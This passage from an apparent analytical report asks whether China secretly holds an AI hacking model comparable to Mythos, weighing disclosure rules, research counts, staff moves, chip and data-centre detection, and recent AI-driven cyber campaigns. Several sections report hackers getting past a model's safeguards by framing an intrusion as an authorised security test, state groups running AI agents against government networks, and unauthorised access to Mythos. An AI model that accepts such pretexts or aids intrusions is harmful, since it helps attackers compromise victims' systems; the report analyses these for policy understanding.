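A broader rule followed in September 2021. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of finding them. Researchers may not publish details of a flaw before a repair is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish code showing how to exploit a flaw, or exaggerate its severity. In December 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because Alibaba Cloud had not reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely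 used piece of logging software.

The ministry must pass the reports to the police ministry and to China's computer emergency response team. The team runs another public flaw database, and a regional MSS office is one of the partners with access to its reports. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government, so the rule gives the state a supply of unpatched flaws whether or not anyone uses AI to find them.

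The rule changed the public counts so that the two databases suggested opposite trends in Chinese flaw research. The emergency team's database published fewer flaws after 2021. Its entries for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as factories and power plants, fell from a few hundred a year in 2018–2020 to ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso think the team was probably waiting for flaws to be fixed before publishing them. CNNVD's count kept rising, but Cary and Del Rosso could trace each of its entries to information already public elsewhere.

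Neither count includes what companies tell the MSS privately. As of 2023, 151 companies belonged to CNNVD's support scheme, up from 15 in 2016. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that, if every member meets its quota, the companies employ at least 1,190 flaw researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Outsiders cannot check how many flaws the companies actually supply, because CNNVD credits its entries to public sources.

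The absence of a surge in public flaw reports is therefore weak evidence against a secret Chinese system. A model that could find thousands of flaws might produce such a surge, as happened after Mythos Preview, but under the rule a Chinese lab's reports would go first to the ministry and might stay out of public view for months. A surge would also be ambiguous, because Chinese firms can still advertise their finds, as Z.ai did with its disclosure site and 360 did when it claimed 1,000 AI-found flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*.

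### Counts of Chinese research

There seems to be no recent public count of Chinese papers on AI for cyber operations. Recent counts cover AI in general or neighbouring fields, and China's position varies between them.

China produced 35.9% of the world's AI publications in 2025, compared with 45.6% for the European Union, the United States, Canada, Britain, Japan, Korea, Singapore and India combined, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). These figures cover only part of the year, because the paper appeared in September. In research on large language models, the kind of AI behind Mythos, *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranks the United States first and China second throughout the period it covers.

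Software engineering is closer to hacking, because it includes finding and repairing faults in code. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) counts 207 papers using language models from 82 Chinese institutions since 2023. Five institutions appear on more than half of these papers and might publish often enough for a sudden gap to stand out. If we ignore joint papers, the average institution produced about 2.5 papers over four calendar years, and at that rate it would have a roughly even chance of publishing nothing in a given year. A Flyorov-style search for gaps among the smaller groups would therefore often raise false alarms.

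*Academics, AI, and APTs*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined six Chinese universities with ties to state hacking groups. Their researchers published extensively on AI and cybersecurity, particularly on defensive subjects such as spotting unusual network activity and classifying malware. CSET also saw the research moving from academic journals to forums run for the security services, so a count of journal articles would have missed work that was still going on.

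CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* describes at least seven Chinese competitions in automated flaw-finding and repair, starting in 2017. A military university won the first, and within two years the armed forces were running their own. So China was clearly interested in automated hacking well before Mythos. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions "suggestions" that China may have built its own version of Mythos a few years ago, but offers no evidence for them. The contests make such a project somewhat easier to imagine, but they don't show that China built anything comparable to Mythos.

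### Why counts mislead

Academics publish to win jobs, promotions and grants, so if a ministry funds a new subject, papers on it will multiply within a year or two even if no one has made a breakthrough. The number of papers is a better guide to how many people work on a subject than to how good the best system is, which can depend more on one well-funded team than on the volume of published research.

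Search terms can also be misleading. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), a count of AI governance research, includes 13 Chinese and 13 American papers on "exploiting vulnerabilities". In European law, that phrase refers to AI that takes advantage of vulnerable people, for example because of their age or a disability, rather than to hacking. Vocabulary also changes. A researcher who once wrote about "automated exploit generation" might now write about "security agents", so a search for the old phrase would show a decline even though the work continued.

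Military writing needs similar care. Recorded Future (2025) collected papers, patents and procurement records from the Chinese armed forces and defence industry to study their interest in generative AI for intelligence work. The company warns that these sources do not necessarily represent official policy. An officer's article may propose a system that nobody has agreed to build. A project that was classified from the start produces no articles, so outsiders would not see publication stop.

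When a lab stops publishing, the more likely reason is often commercial. Companies keep their methods secret so that competitors cannot copy them. Since 2021, Chinese law has also barred researchers from publishing code that exploits a security flaw, so a Chinese team whose AI writes excellent exploits could not publish its full results.

Nobody appears to have documented a silence among Chinese researchers in this field like the one Flyorov noticed. A convincing case would show that several named researchers from a team that had published steadily all stopped within a few months of one another, while comparable teams kept publishing. Such a silence would also take time to detect, because papers often come out months after the work is done. A team that began withholding new work when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 might still have had older papers appearing that autumn.

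## What staff movements and computing power reveal

A developer can avoid releasing a model or publishing research about it, but it still needs people to build the model and chips to train it. Colleagues, recruiters and reporters notice when well-known researchers change jobs, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment that large collections of chips need. Either kind of evidence could in principle expose a model that no outsider has tested.

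### What observers watch among staff

AI companies hire and lose people all the time, so none of the events below is suspicious in itself. They are evidence of a secret project only if the details fit one better than they fit ordinary business.

| Event | With a secret programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A lab hires security researchers | It fills the jobs quietly, and the new staff never mention their work | It advertises the jobs, and the staff test models or build products |
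| Authors vanish from papers | Several people from one team vanish together, and no new employer turns up | People leave many different teams and reappear at competitors or startups |
| Researchers move from American to Chinese labs | Some of them drop out of sight | Their new employers give them public roles |
| Officials limit travel | One small team faces tighter limits than its colleagues | The limits cover anyone with valuable knowledge |

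Most of these signs depend on a programme taking people out of visible jobs. If the state absorbed part of an existing company, as Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk expects, hardly anyone would appear to change jobs.

Security hiring is easy to misread. According to World Journal's *中企在美搶AI頂尖人才 開出薪水「高50%」*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by Rest of World, the Chinese AI company MiniMax was advertising 16 jobs in San Francisco and wanted specialists in finance, law, life sciences and cybersecurity. A lab that sells to several professions needs experts from each, and a secret state project would be unlikely to recruit in California. DeepSeek had about 150 openings in China, mainly for work on AI agents and their infrastructure. The same skills would help a team build a system to attack networks, so the job titles are weak evidence of what DeepSeek is building.

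### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

The most detailed public record of who works at a leading Chinese lab comes from Stanford's Hoover Institution. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's first five papers. Hoover's June 2026 update added the papers on DeepSeek V3.2 and V4.

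| | First five papers | All seven papers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Careers spent only at Chinese institutions | 111 of 201 with known careers (55.2%) | 145 of 271 (53.5%) |
| Any past or present post at a US institution | 49 | 80 |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |

The last row is the most useful for detecting a secret project. Anyone who appears on all seven papers must also appear on the first five, so the 31 people in both counts should be the same. That means none of DeepSeek's most regular authors had stopped appearing on its papers by April 2026.

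Being listed as an author doesn't prove that someone still works at DeepSeek, however. The V4 paper lists nearly 300 research and engineering authors and marks ten of them as having left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). A researcher who had moved to secret work could also still be listed, with or without a mark. The paper describes work that DeepSeek did before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview or only shortly afterwards, so it can't show whether the company reassigned anyone in response.

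Some of the career data look doubtful. Zegart and Johnston list Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current employers of DeepSeek's authors. Some of these jobs may belong to other people with the same names, who are easy to confuse with the authors when the catalogue records Chinese names in Latin letters. A search for missing authors would have the same problem, because a namesake's new paper could make a missing author seem to be still publishing.

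State ties are also too common to be a useful warning sign. Of the 211 authors whose records Zegart and Johnston could examine, 53 had ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, or one of its institutes.

### Moves between companies and countries

Chinese AI researchers change employers so often that a few secret transfers would be hard to detect. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the country's big internet companies in the year to November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which relays the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, the ByteDance unit that builds its main models, and roughly 30 of them joined Tencent. An investigator would have to trace the other 40 or so one by one before calling any of them missing. If another 20 had left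 for a secret project, the total would have been about 90, and outsiders had no reason to expect 70 rather than 90.

A leading author may disappear from a lab's papers simply because a competitor hired them. Guo Daya was on all five of DeepSeek's early papers and was a core contributor to R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous. In April 2026 the business outlet LatePost reported that ByteDance had hired him, for pay that could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year (Wang 2026, *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*). ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* notes that other DeepSeek contributors went to Tencent, Xiaomi and DeepRoute. Competitors had paid these people more, but someone who watched only DeepSeek's publications would see several experienced people stop appearing within a year and might suspect that the state had recruited them.

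Moves from American labs get more attention, and VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì* lists several prominent ones. Wu Yonghui left a vice president's job at Google DeepMind in February 2025 to run ByteDance's Seed, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent that December. Tian Yonglong, who had worked at both American companies, joined Tencent in mid-2026. All three took senior posts at companies with public products, which is consistent with commercial rather than secret work.

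These hires may still affect the actual lag between American and Chinese developers. A former employee brings some knowledge of unreleased models and methods, though it is incomplete and goes out of date.

In the Hoover update, 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is weak evidence that Chinese researchers usually go home, because a sample of people who worked on a Chinese company's papers was always likely to include many people living in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) used a fairer method, checking where a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2019 were working later. Of the 100 Chinese researchers then at American institutions, 87 were still in the United States in 2025 and ten had returned to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

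Broader figures also show that few AI researchers move to China. World Journal cites a Carnegie China estimate that in 2025 China lost 1,729 more AI researchers than it gained, while the United States gained 2,145 more than it lost. Foreigners are rarer still, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that 30 Chinese researchers work on AI in the United States for each one who moved the other way. Returning experts are therefore few enough for outsiders to track individually, and a secret programme that relied on them would run a greater risk of exposure than one staffed by people who had never left.

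### Limits on travel

The Chinese government has for years restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state firms. In 2026 it extended these restrictions to private AI companies. The controls started at DeepSeek, and other private firms then began asking top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. In May, Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cited unnamed sources saying that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. According to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), the focus on AI and the extension to the private sector were new.

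China tightened its border regulations in September. Officials could stop citizens from leaving if they had endangered industrial or technological security by breaching technology export rules, according to *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Officials planned to extend the requirement to more people over time.

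The travel restrictions cover far more people than a secret hacking team would include. Startup founders and chip executives need approval too, and many of the researchers work on models that their companies publish. The restrictions can look like a sign of a state-controlled model programme because they resemble a detail in ChinaTalk's fictional story about one, in which researchers who work for the government have to surrender their passports.

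The government also had a commercial reason to act. Meta had agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI startup with Chinese roots, and Beijing blocked the deal in April. Bloomberg describes the restrictions as a way to stop know-how from reaching the United States, though not necessarily as a response to Manus. A government with no secret model would have the same motive, so the restrictions are very weak evidence that one exists. A narrower rule would be better evidence, such as one that barred a single company's security team from traveling while its other researchers still attended foreign conferences.

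The travel restrictions make leaks less likely, because people who can't travel have fewer private conversations with foreigners. The absence of leaks from Chinese labs is therefore weaker evidence than it was before that they have no undisclosed capabilities.

### Whether a small circle can keep a secret

Zhang doubts that China could easily staff a secret project from its small circle of star researchers, and press coverage of their job moves supports her. Reporters found out about Guo's move to ByteDance, and in November they reported that Pang Tianyu had left Tencent less than nine months after it hired him from a Singapore lab. If someone that prominent stopped publishing and took no visible job, former colleagues would probably ask where he had gone.

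China's wider pool of AI researchers is much larger. DeepSeek alone credited 133 more authors in 2026 than a year earlier. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports Carnegie China's finding that the country's share of the world's top AI researchers rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025. More than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers have never held a post abroad, so few people outside China would notice their absence. A programme that could manage with capable but little-known engineers would avoid much of the difficulty Zhang describes.

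Larger teams are also more likely to be exposed. Suppose each member independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing the project in a given year. A team of 200 would have about a 63% chance of exposure that year (1 − 0.995^200), and a team of 20 about a 10% chance. Real leaks are not independent, because close supervision may reduce them across a team and one unhappy group may produce several.

Gossip inside the circle also has to reach someone who will publish it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well as checks on AI treaties. But they mean checks that governments have agreed to, and China has no such agreement with anyone over hacking models. A Chinese engineer whose family needs permission to travel would take a serious risk by talking to a foreign reporter. It is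 therefore hard to keep a secret from other researchers in Beijing when the circle is close-knit, but the US government might still not learn of it.

### Why chips limit large training runs

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The number a developer can carry out depends on its chips and its patience:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

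Analysts often measure other chips against Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10^15 operations a second in typical AI training. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would complete about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed international agreements on AI, two of which would ban training runs above 10^27 operations. A run of that size would take about eight years on 10,000 H100s, or nine or ten months on 100,000 at the same efficiency. These limits are policy choices, not estimates of what Mythos Preview required, but the training times show why a developer with few chips can't make up for the shortage just by running them longer. Better training methods help by getting more skill from each operation, so the same chips can support stronger models over time.

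DeepSeek has already run into this limit. According to ChinaTalk, insiders told a Chinese outlet that the company had put off training V4 to generate images and other media mainly because it lacked computing power and cash.

The state could get around such a shortage by taking chips from several companies. In ChinaTalk's story, it "persuades" other developers to sign over computing power in China and at rented data centres in Southeast Asia. Outsiders might then see several labs delay models or limit customers' use at about the same time. But American export controls could cause the same shortages, so observers would also need to see one favoured company gaining capacity.

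### Counting the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, 1.12 million are in the count for China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have at most roughly a million chips, a limit far too high to rule out a secret Chinese project.

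The 1.12 million figure, about 5.5% of the world total, is an unreliable measure of what China can use. Smuggled chips may be among those with unknown owners, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad probably count towards another country's total. Zhang is still right that no one has a confident estimate of China's computing power.

A project with 10,000 chips would use less than 1% of the 1.12 million, and one with 100,000 would use about 9%. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pretraining. If they shared the 1.12 million chips equally, each would have about 93,000. A secret run on 100,000 chips would take more than one company's share, and its customers would notice. A run on 10,000 would take about a tenth, which a company could explain as research. Real holdings are uneven, and the largest companies could probably hide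 more.

### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI has located the facilities that house about three million frontier chips, or 15% of the world's total. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from satellite images, permits and company documents. Most of the rest are probably in ordinary buildings that it did not try to find.

How easily outsiders can spot a site depends mostly on how it gets rid of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes, measured in H100 equivalents.

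| Size | Power | Cooling equipment | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on such a small building | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units, also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Hard to tell apart |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | No |

In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. There were only four of these, and the comparison relies on American building statistics. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than the researchers who publish such tests.

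Electricity records are not much better as evidence. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also use power steadily day and night, so heavy, constant use is not enough to identify an AI developer. Foreign investigators would also need Chinese utilities to cooperate to see their records.

All this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. An owner could also split the work across several sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of hunting for secret buildings, partly because new training methods let several data centres act as one. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would total 100,000 chips, and each site would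 be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Coordinating them would slow the training somewhat.

Zhang points out that a secret project could be housed in an ordinary data centre, so a state may not need a hidden building.

### The cost of adapting an existing model

Staff and chip counts are most useful for detecting a project that trains a frontier model from scratch. A security service could avoid most of that work by taking a strong open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3, and training it further on hacking.

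No one seems to have published a measurement of how much computing power or money such an adaptation takes. One clue is a treaty proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, which would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations but cap further training of existing models at 10^23, a tenth as much. On the earlier assumptions, 100 H100s, which would fit in a shipping container, could carry out 10^23 operations in about 29 days. The limit is a precaution, so it doesn't prove that training on this scale would produce Mythos-level hacking ability.

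A model that learns hacking by trial and error, as GLM-5.3 partly did, uses computing power on each attempt, so the cost of this practice can also be roughly estimated. A full run of The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. At that rate, 100,000 practice attacks of the same length would cost about $4.6 million. The number of attempts is a guess, and shorter exercises on a developer's own chips would cost less. An intelligence service could afford $4.6 million, and perhaps a large criminal group could too.

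A reported training cost can leave out most of what a developer spent. DeepSeek said it spent about $6 million training its V3 model, but Zegart and Johnston note that this covered only the final training run and that outside experts put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars. An adaptation project would also involve failed experiments, and it would need security experts to build realistic exercises and check the results.

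DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model further, so R1 gives some idea of the staff such work requires. The R1 paper lists 194 contributors, almost as many as the V3 paper's 197 authors, but only 18 are named as core contributors, which suggests that a small group led the work. Some of the 194 may be listed for work on V3 that R1 reused. A group that downloaded someone else's model would not need those people, though it might also lack their knowledge of how the model worked.

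The quality of the starting model limits what adaptation can achieve. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill when Moonshot left cyber material out of its training, which suggests that the skill came from general programming and reasoning ability. If the same is true of other models, a small team could make GLM-5.3 better at hacking but would struggle to match a much better general model such as GPT-6 Astra. To match it, the team would need access to a stronger base model or enough chips to train one.

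If searches for missing researchers and hidden data centres find nothing, that is reasonable evidence against a secret training run with 100,000 chips and hundreds of staff. It is almost no evidence against 20 people spending a few months improving a downloaded model on a few hundred chips, because neither search could be expected to find a project that small.

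## What attacks and official reactions reveal

A small team that improved a downloaded model could go undetected by any search for missing researchers or hidden data centres. But it would presumably want to use the improved model, and security firms sometimes recover the tools that hackers leave behind. In several recent cases, Chinese or Chinese-speaking hackers were using AI that anyone can buy or download. This may suggest that the hackers had nothing better, and Beijing's alarm about Mythos may suggest the same about China, but neither is proof.

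### Three campaigns

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers, whom it calls GTG-1002, had misused Claude Code. The hackers relied on a product from an American company that could watch what they did and eventually banned their accounts.

The second campaign hit an Asian government in July 2026. The Israeli security firm Dream revealed it on August 12, and the Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* describes a four-day operation in which the hackers ran up to eight AI agents at once and mapped 21 government systems. They got into at least 85 accounts, took more than 2,500 personnel records, and then turned to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. They built their platform from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free programs for running AI agents, neither of which was designed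 for hacking.

Dream saw a high probability of a Chinese connection because the operators wrote to one another in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but it did not formally blame any country. A day later, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack from overseas without mentioning China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. The ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents, whereas headlines called the attack "autonomous". Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, called it "near-autonomous" in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* because people had chosen the targets and assembled the software. He added that the hackers had exploited familiar weaknesses in how the agencies protected staff accounts.

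Dream could not tell which model powered the agents. The one clue is that the hackers got around the model's safeguards by presenting the intrusion as an authorised security test. They would hardly have needed this pretext with a model that a state had secretly trained for hacking, so the model was probably a public one. But they could have given any model the same instructions out of habit.

The third campaign began on October 17, 2026. The American security firm CrowdStrike attributed it to Vapor Panda, a Chinese group it has tracked since 2021. According to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the hackers used DeepSeek's model and another commercial one to run ARTEX, a program that directs AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. ARTEX was developed in China, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing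 Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. Over 11 days, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy.

It's unclear how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike told Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool to compromise 140 sensitive*, that about 70% did, compromising roughly 140 organisations, but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. Its own report confirmed that the hackers had gone on to work inside the networks of nine organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek Against 200+* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from a government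 or a victim.

A Greek official has since lent some support to CrowdStrike's report, which describes an attack on an unnamed Greek government body. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* reports that Michalis Bletsas, the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority, blamed a known Chinese group for a similar attack on the foreign ministry.

The Greek case also shows that an intrusion may require little skill in building exploits. The human operator gave an agent a 2022 file containing the organisation's digital keys, which the organisation had probably never replaced, and the agent used them to get in. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that the campaign differed from older ones only in speed and scale. A person typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while the agents could exceed 1,500.

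The hackers also used a large number of tokens on each target. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* gives an estimate of 1.4 billion input tokens for one intrusion attempt. That is 14 times UK AISI's limit for each Mythos Preview attempt on The Last Ones, although agents reread the same text many times, so the total overstates the new work. An ordinary model given that many tokens can do considerable damage to a badly maintained network.

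### Why hackers may not use their best model

GTG-1002's choice of Claude is the most informative of the three. A spy who uses a foreign company's model lets that company watch and can lose access at any moment. A group with an equally good model of its own would have had little reason to accept those risks. Released Chinese models were also far behind in 2025, so GTG-1002 probably had nothing as good as Claude. But this is evidence about only one group, from months before Anthropic's staff had Mythos.

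DeepSeek's model carries no such risk because hackers can download it and run it on their own machines. Vapor Panda may have done this to save money, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Its use of DeepSeek is therefore much weaker evidence that it had no better model.

The group apparently didn't rely on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had been free to download since August and had beaten DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Anthropic's exploit benchmark. V4.1 Flash may still have been a sensible choice, since it had proved cheap and very good at testing web applications, which ARTEX scans for flaws. But if the hackers could pass over a free model that was better at building exploits, they could also have left a secret one unused.

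The hackers' second model is unidentified, but Korea JoongAng Daily says they may have paid for subscriptions to other advanced models. If one was American, they accepted some risk of exposure to get something that DeepSeek lacked. In a separate campaign against Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, suspected Chinese state hackers used DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands, according to the security firm Deepwatch. That also suggests the Chinese tools available to them lacked something, although they may have valued Claude Code's software more than the model behind it.

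Cost alone could explain why a state with a better model would use a cheap one for most of its work. Two hundred intrusion attempts at 1.4 billion tokens each would use 280 billion tokens. Opus 4.6 cost UK AISI about 70 times as much per run of The Last Ones as V4-Pro did, so using a large model could make a mass campaign far more expensive. It would also occupy chips that China needs elsewhere.

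Public tools make hackers harder to identify, too. Microsoft linked other attacks using ARTEX to a different group, Storm-0940, and hackers also used it against South Korea's financial sector. A victim who finds ARTEX on a network can't tell from the tool alone who put it there. A model that only one state uses might leave more distinctive traces. Public tools hide hackers only partly, however, since CrowdStrike still tied the October campaign to Vapor Panda through the group's infrastructure.

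The hackers may not have had access to the state's best system. China's intelligence service, armed forces and contractors run separate operations, and a closely guarded model in one office would not automatically reach the others. People with no state model make similar choices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a man in Zhuhai who used DeepSeek with Hermes while trying out four other Chinese model families, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. His agent failed in three attempts it made alone, and Unit 42, the research team that found him, attributed the campaign's confirmed impact to his manual work. If an individual and a state-backed group both choose DeepSeek, we can infer little from that choice about which models a government keeps secret.

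A state might also save its best model for targets that nothing else can breach. Using a rare exploit on an organisation that hadn't changed its keys since 2022 would waste it, and every use risks discovery. Vapor Panda's ARTEX controller, for example, intermittently exposed the group's tools, target files and records of what the agents had done. If the controller had been running a secret model, CrowdStrike might now know about it.

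The way investigators found these campaigns also biases the evidence:

| Campaign | Model | Agent software | How investigators saw inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | Claude | Claude Code | Anthropic could see the accounts |
| Taiwan (July 2026) | Unknown | Hermes and OpenClaw | Dream found the hackers' files online |
| Vapor Panda (October 2026) | DeepSeek and an unidentified model | ARTEX | The hackers' own server exposed its files |

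Two of the groups left their files exposed, and the third used a product its owner was monitoring. Hackers careful enough to protect a secret model would be much less likely to appear in this table.

Even without that bias, a few cases would be limited evidence. Suppose a state had a secret model and used it in one of every 20 operations. The chance that none of three randomly chosen campaigns involved the model would be about 86% (0.95^3). If the state used it in half its operations, that chance would be only 12.5%. The evidence therefore counts against a state routinely using a secret model, but hardly counts against it holding one in reserve.

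### The number of attacks

An increase in attacks could be a sign of a secret model, but public AI could also cause one. According to the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, cited in OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using AI to do routine tasks and write malware. TeamT5 could not always identify the model but found that DeepSeek's models were popular. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents worldwide in September and 126 in part of October. Some of that rise may come from investigators learning what to look for.

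Between June and mid-September, reports of software flaws reached record levels without a matching rise in cyberattacks, according to Martin. Widespread use of a secret exploit-building model would probably have raised the number of attacks, but using one to spy quietly on a few well-defended targets might not have.

Attacks on hard targets through previously unknown flaws would be stronger evidence of undisclosed AI capabilities than a large number of easy break-ins. Even then, investigators would have to rule out human researchers, particularly since the 2021 reporting rule already gives the MSS a supply of unrepaired flaws. They would also have to rule out the use of American models. In September, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.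 Someone who saw only the resulting attacks might have attributed them to a secret Chinese AI system.

Some evidence suggests that part of the Chinese state wants its own AI hacking tools. Martin describes leaked documents that appear to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries, and potentially for training AI to support such attacks. If the documents are authentic, the effort requires more than public models alone can provide. The documents don't show whether it has produced a model near Mythos's level.

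### Semafor's report of access to Mythos

On June 12, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos and Fable 5 to US citizens, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. The White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news outlet Semafor.

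The claim remains unconfirmed. It came from one unnamed person, and Albergotti wrote that it was unclear which organisation had gained access, how it had done so, or how the White House had found out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave a different reason for the order, saying that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the safeguards and the order, and that the company bans use of its products in China.

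This reply covers only what officials told Anthropic. It doesn't rule out that someone gained access, because a government might not share an intelligence report. The form of the order fits Semafor's account somewhat better than Sacks's, because Americans can evade safeguards as easily as foreigners can. But the administration was using export controls, which are meant to restrict foreigners whatever the reason for imposing them.

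The forecasting firm FutureSearch estimated a roughly 20% chance that a China-linked entity had obtained meaningful access before the order. It thought the suspicion might concern SK Telecom, a South Korean company that almost certainly had legitimate access through Project Glasswing. It considered it highly questionable to call that company China-linked, and thought a political feud between the administration and Anthropic had influenced the allegations. The 20% estimate is subjective, but it seems reasonable for a claim that has one anonymous source and an innocent explanation.

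Unauthorised access was plausible. Fortune had reported in April that a group of users got into Mythos, reportedly by guessing where Anthropic had put it online (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). The breach shows a weakness in Anthropic's controls, but not that any particular Chinese group was responsible for a second one.

Even confirmed access would have limited significance, because Anthropic could have cut the intruders off. The intruders could have trained a model on Mythos's answers, but the appearance of GLM-5.3 two months later doesn't establish a connection. Semafor's account gives no date for the access and no sign that anyone collected enough answers to train on.

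An attempt to reach Mythos would suggest that the group had nothing equal to it, or at least wanted to know what capabilities it faced. CrowdStrike (2026) goes further in the title of its June report on the technology industry, claiming that China steals AI capabilities "It Can’t Build". Theft often means that the thief is behind, but it can also mean that copying is cheaper than research, or that one company needs help while another organisation in the same country does not. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the report and said China opposes hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers pose biggest espionage threat to tech firms, CrowdStrike says*.

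### Beijing's alarm about Mythos

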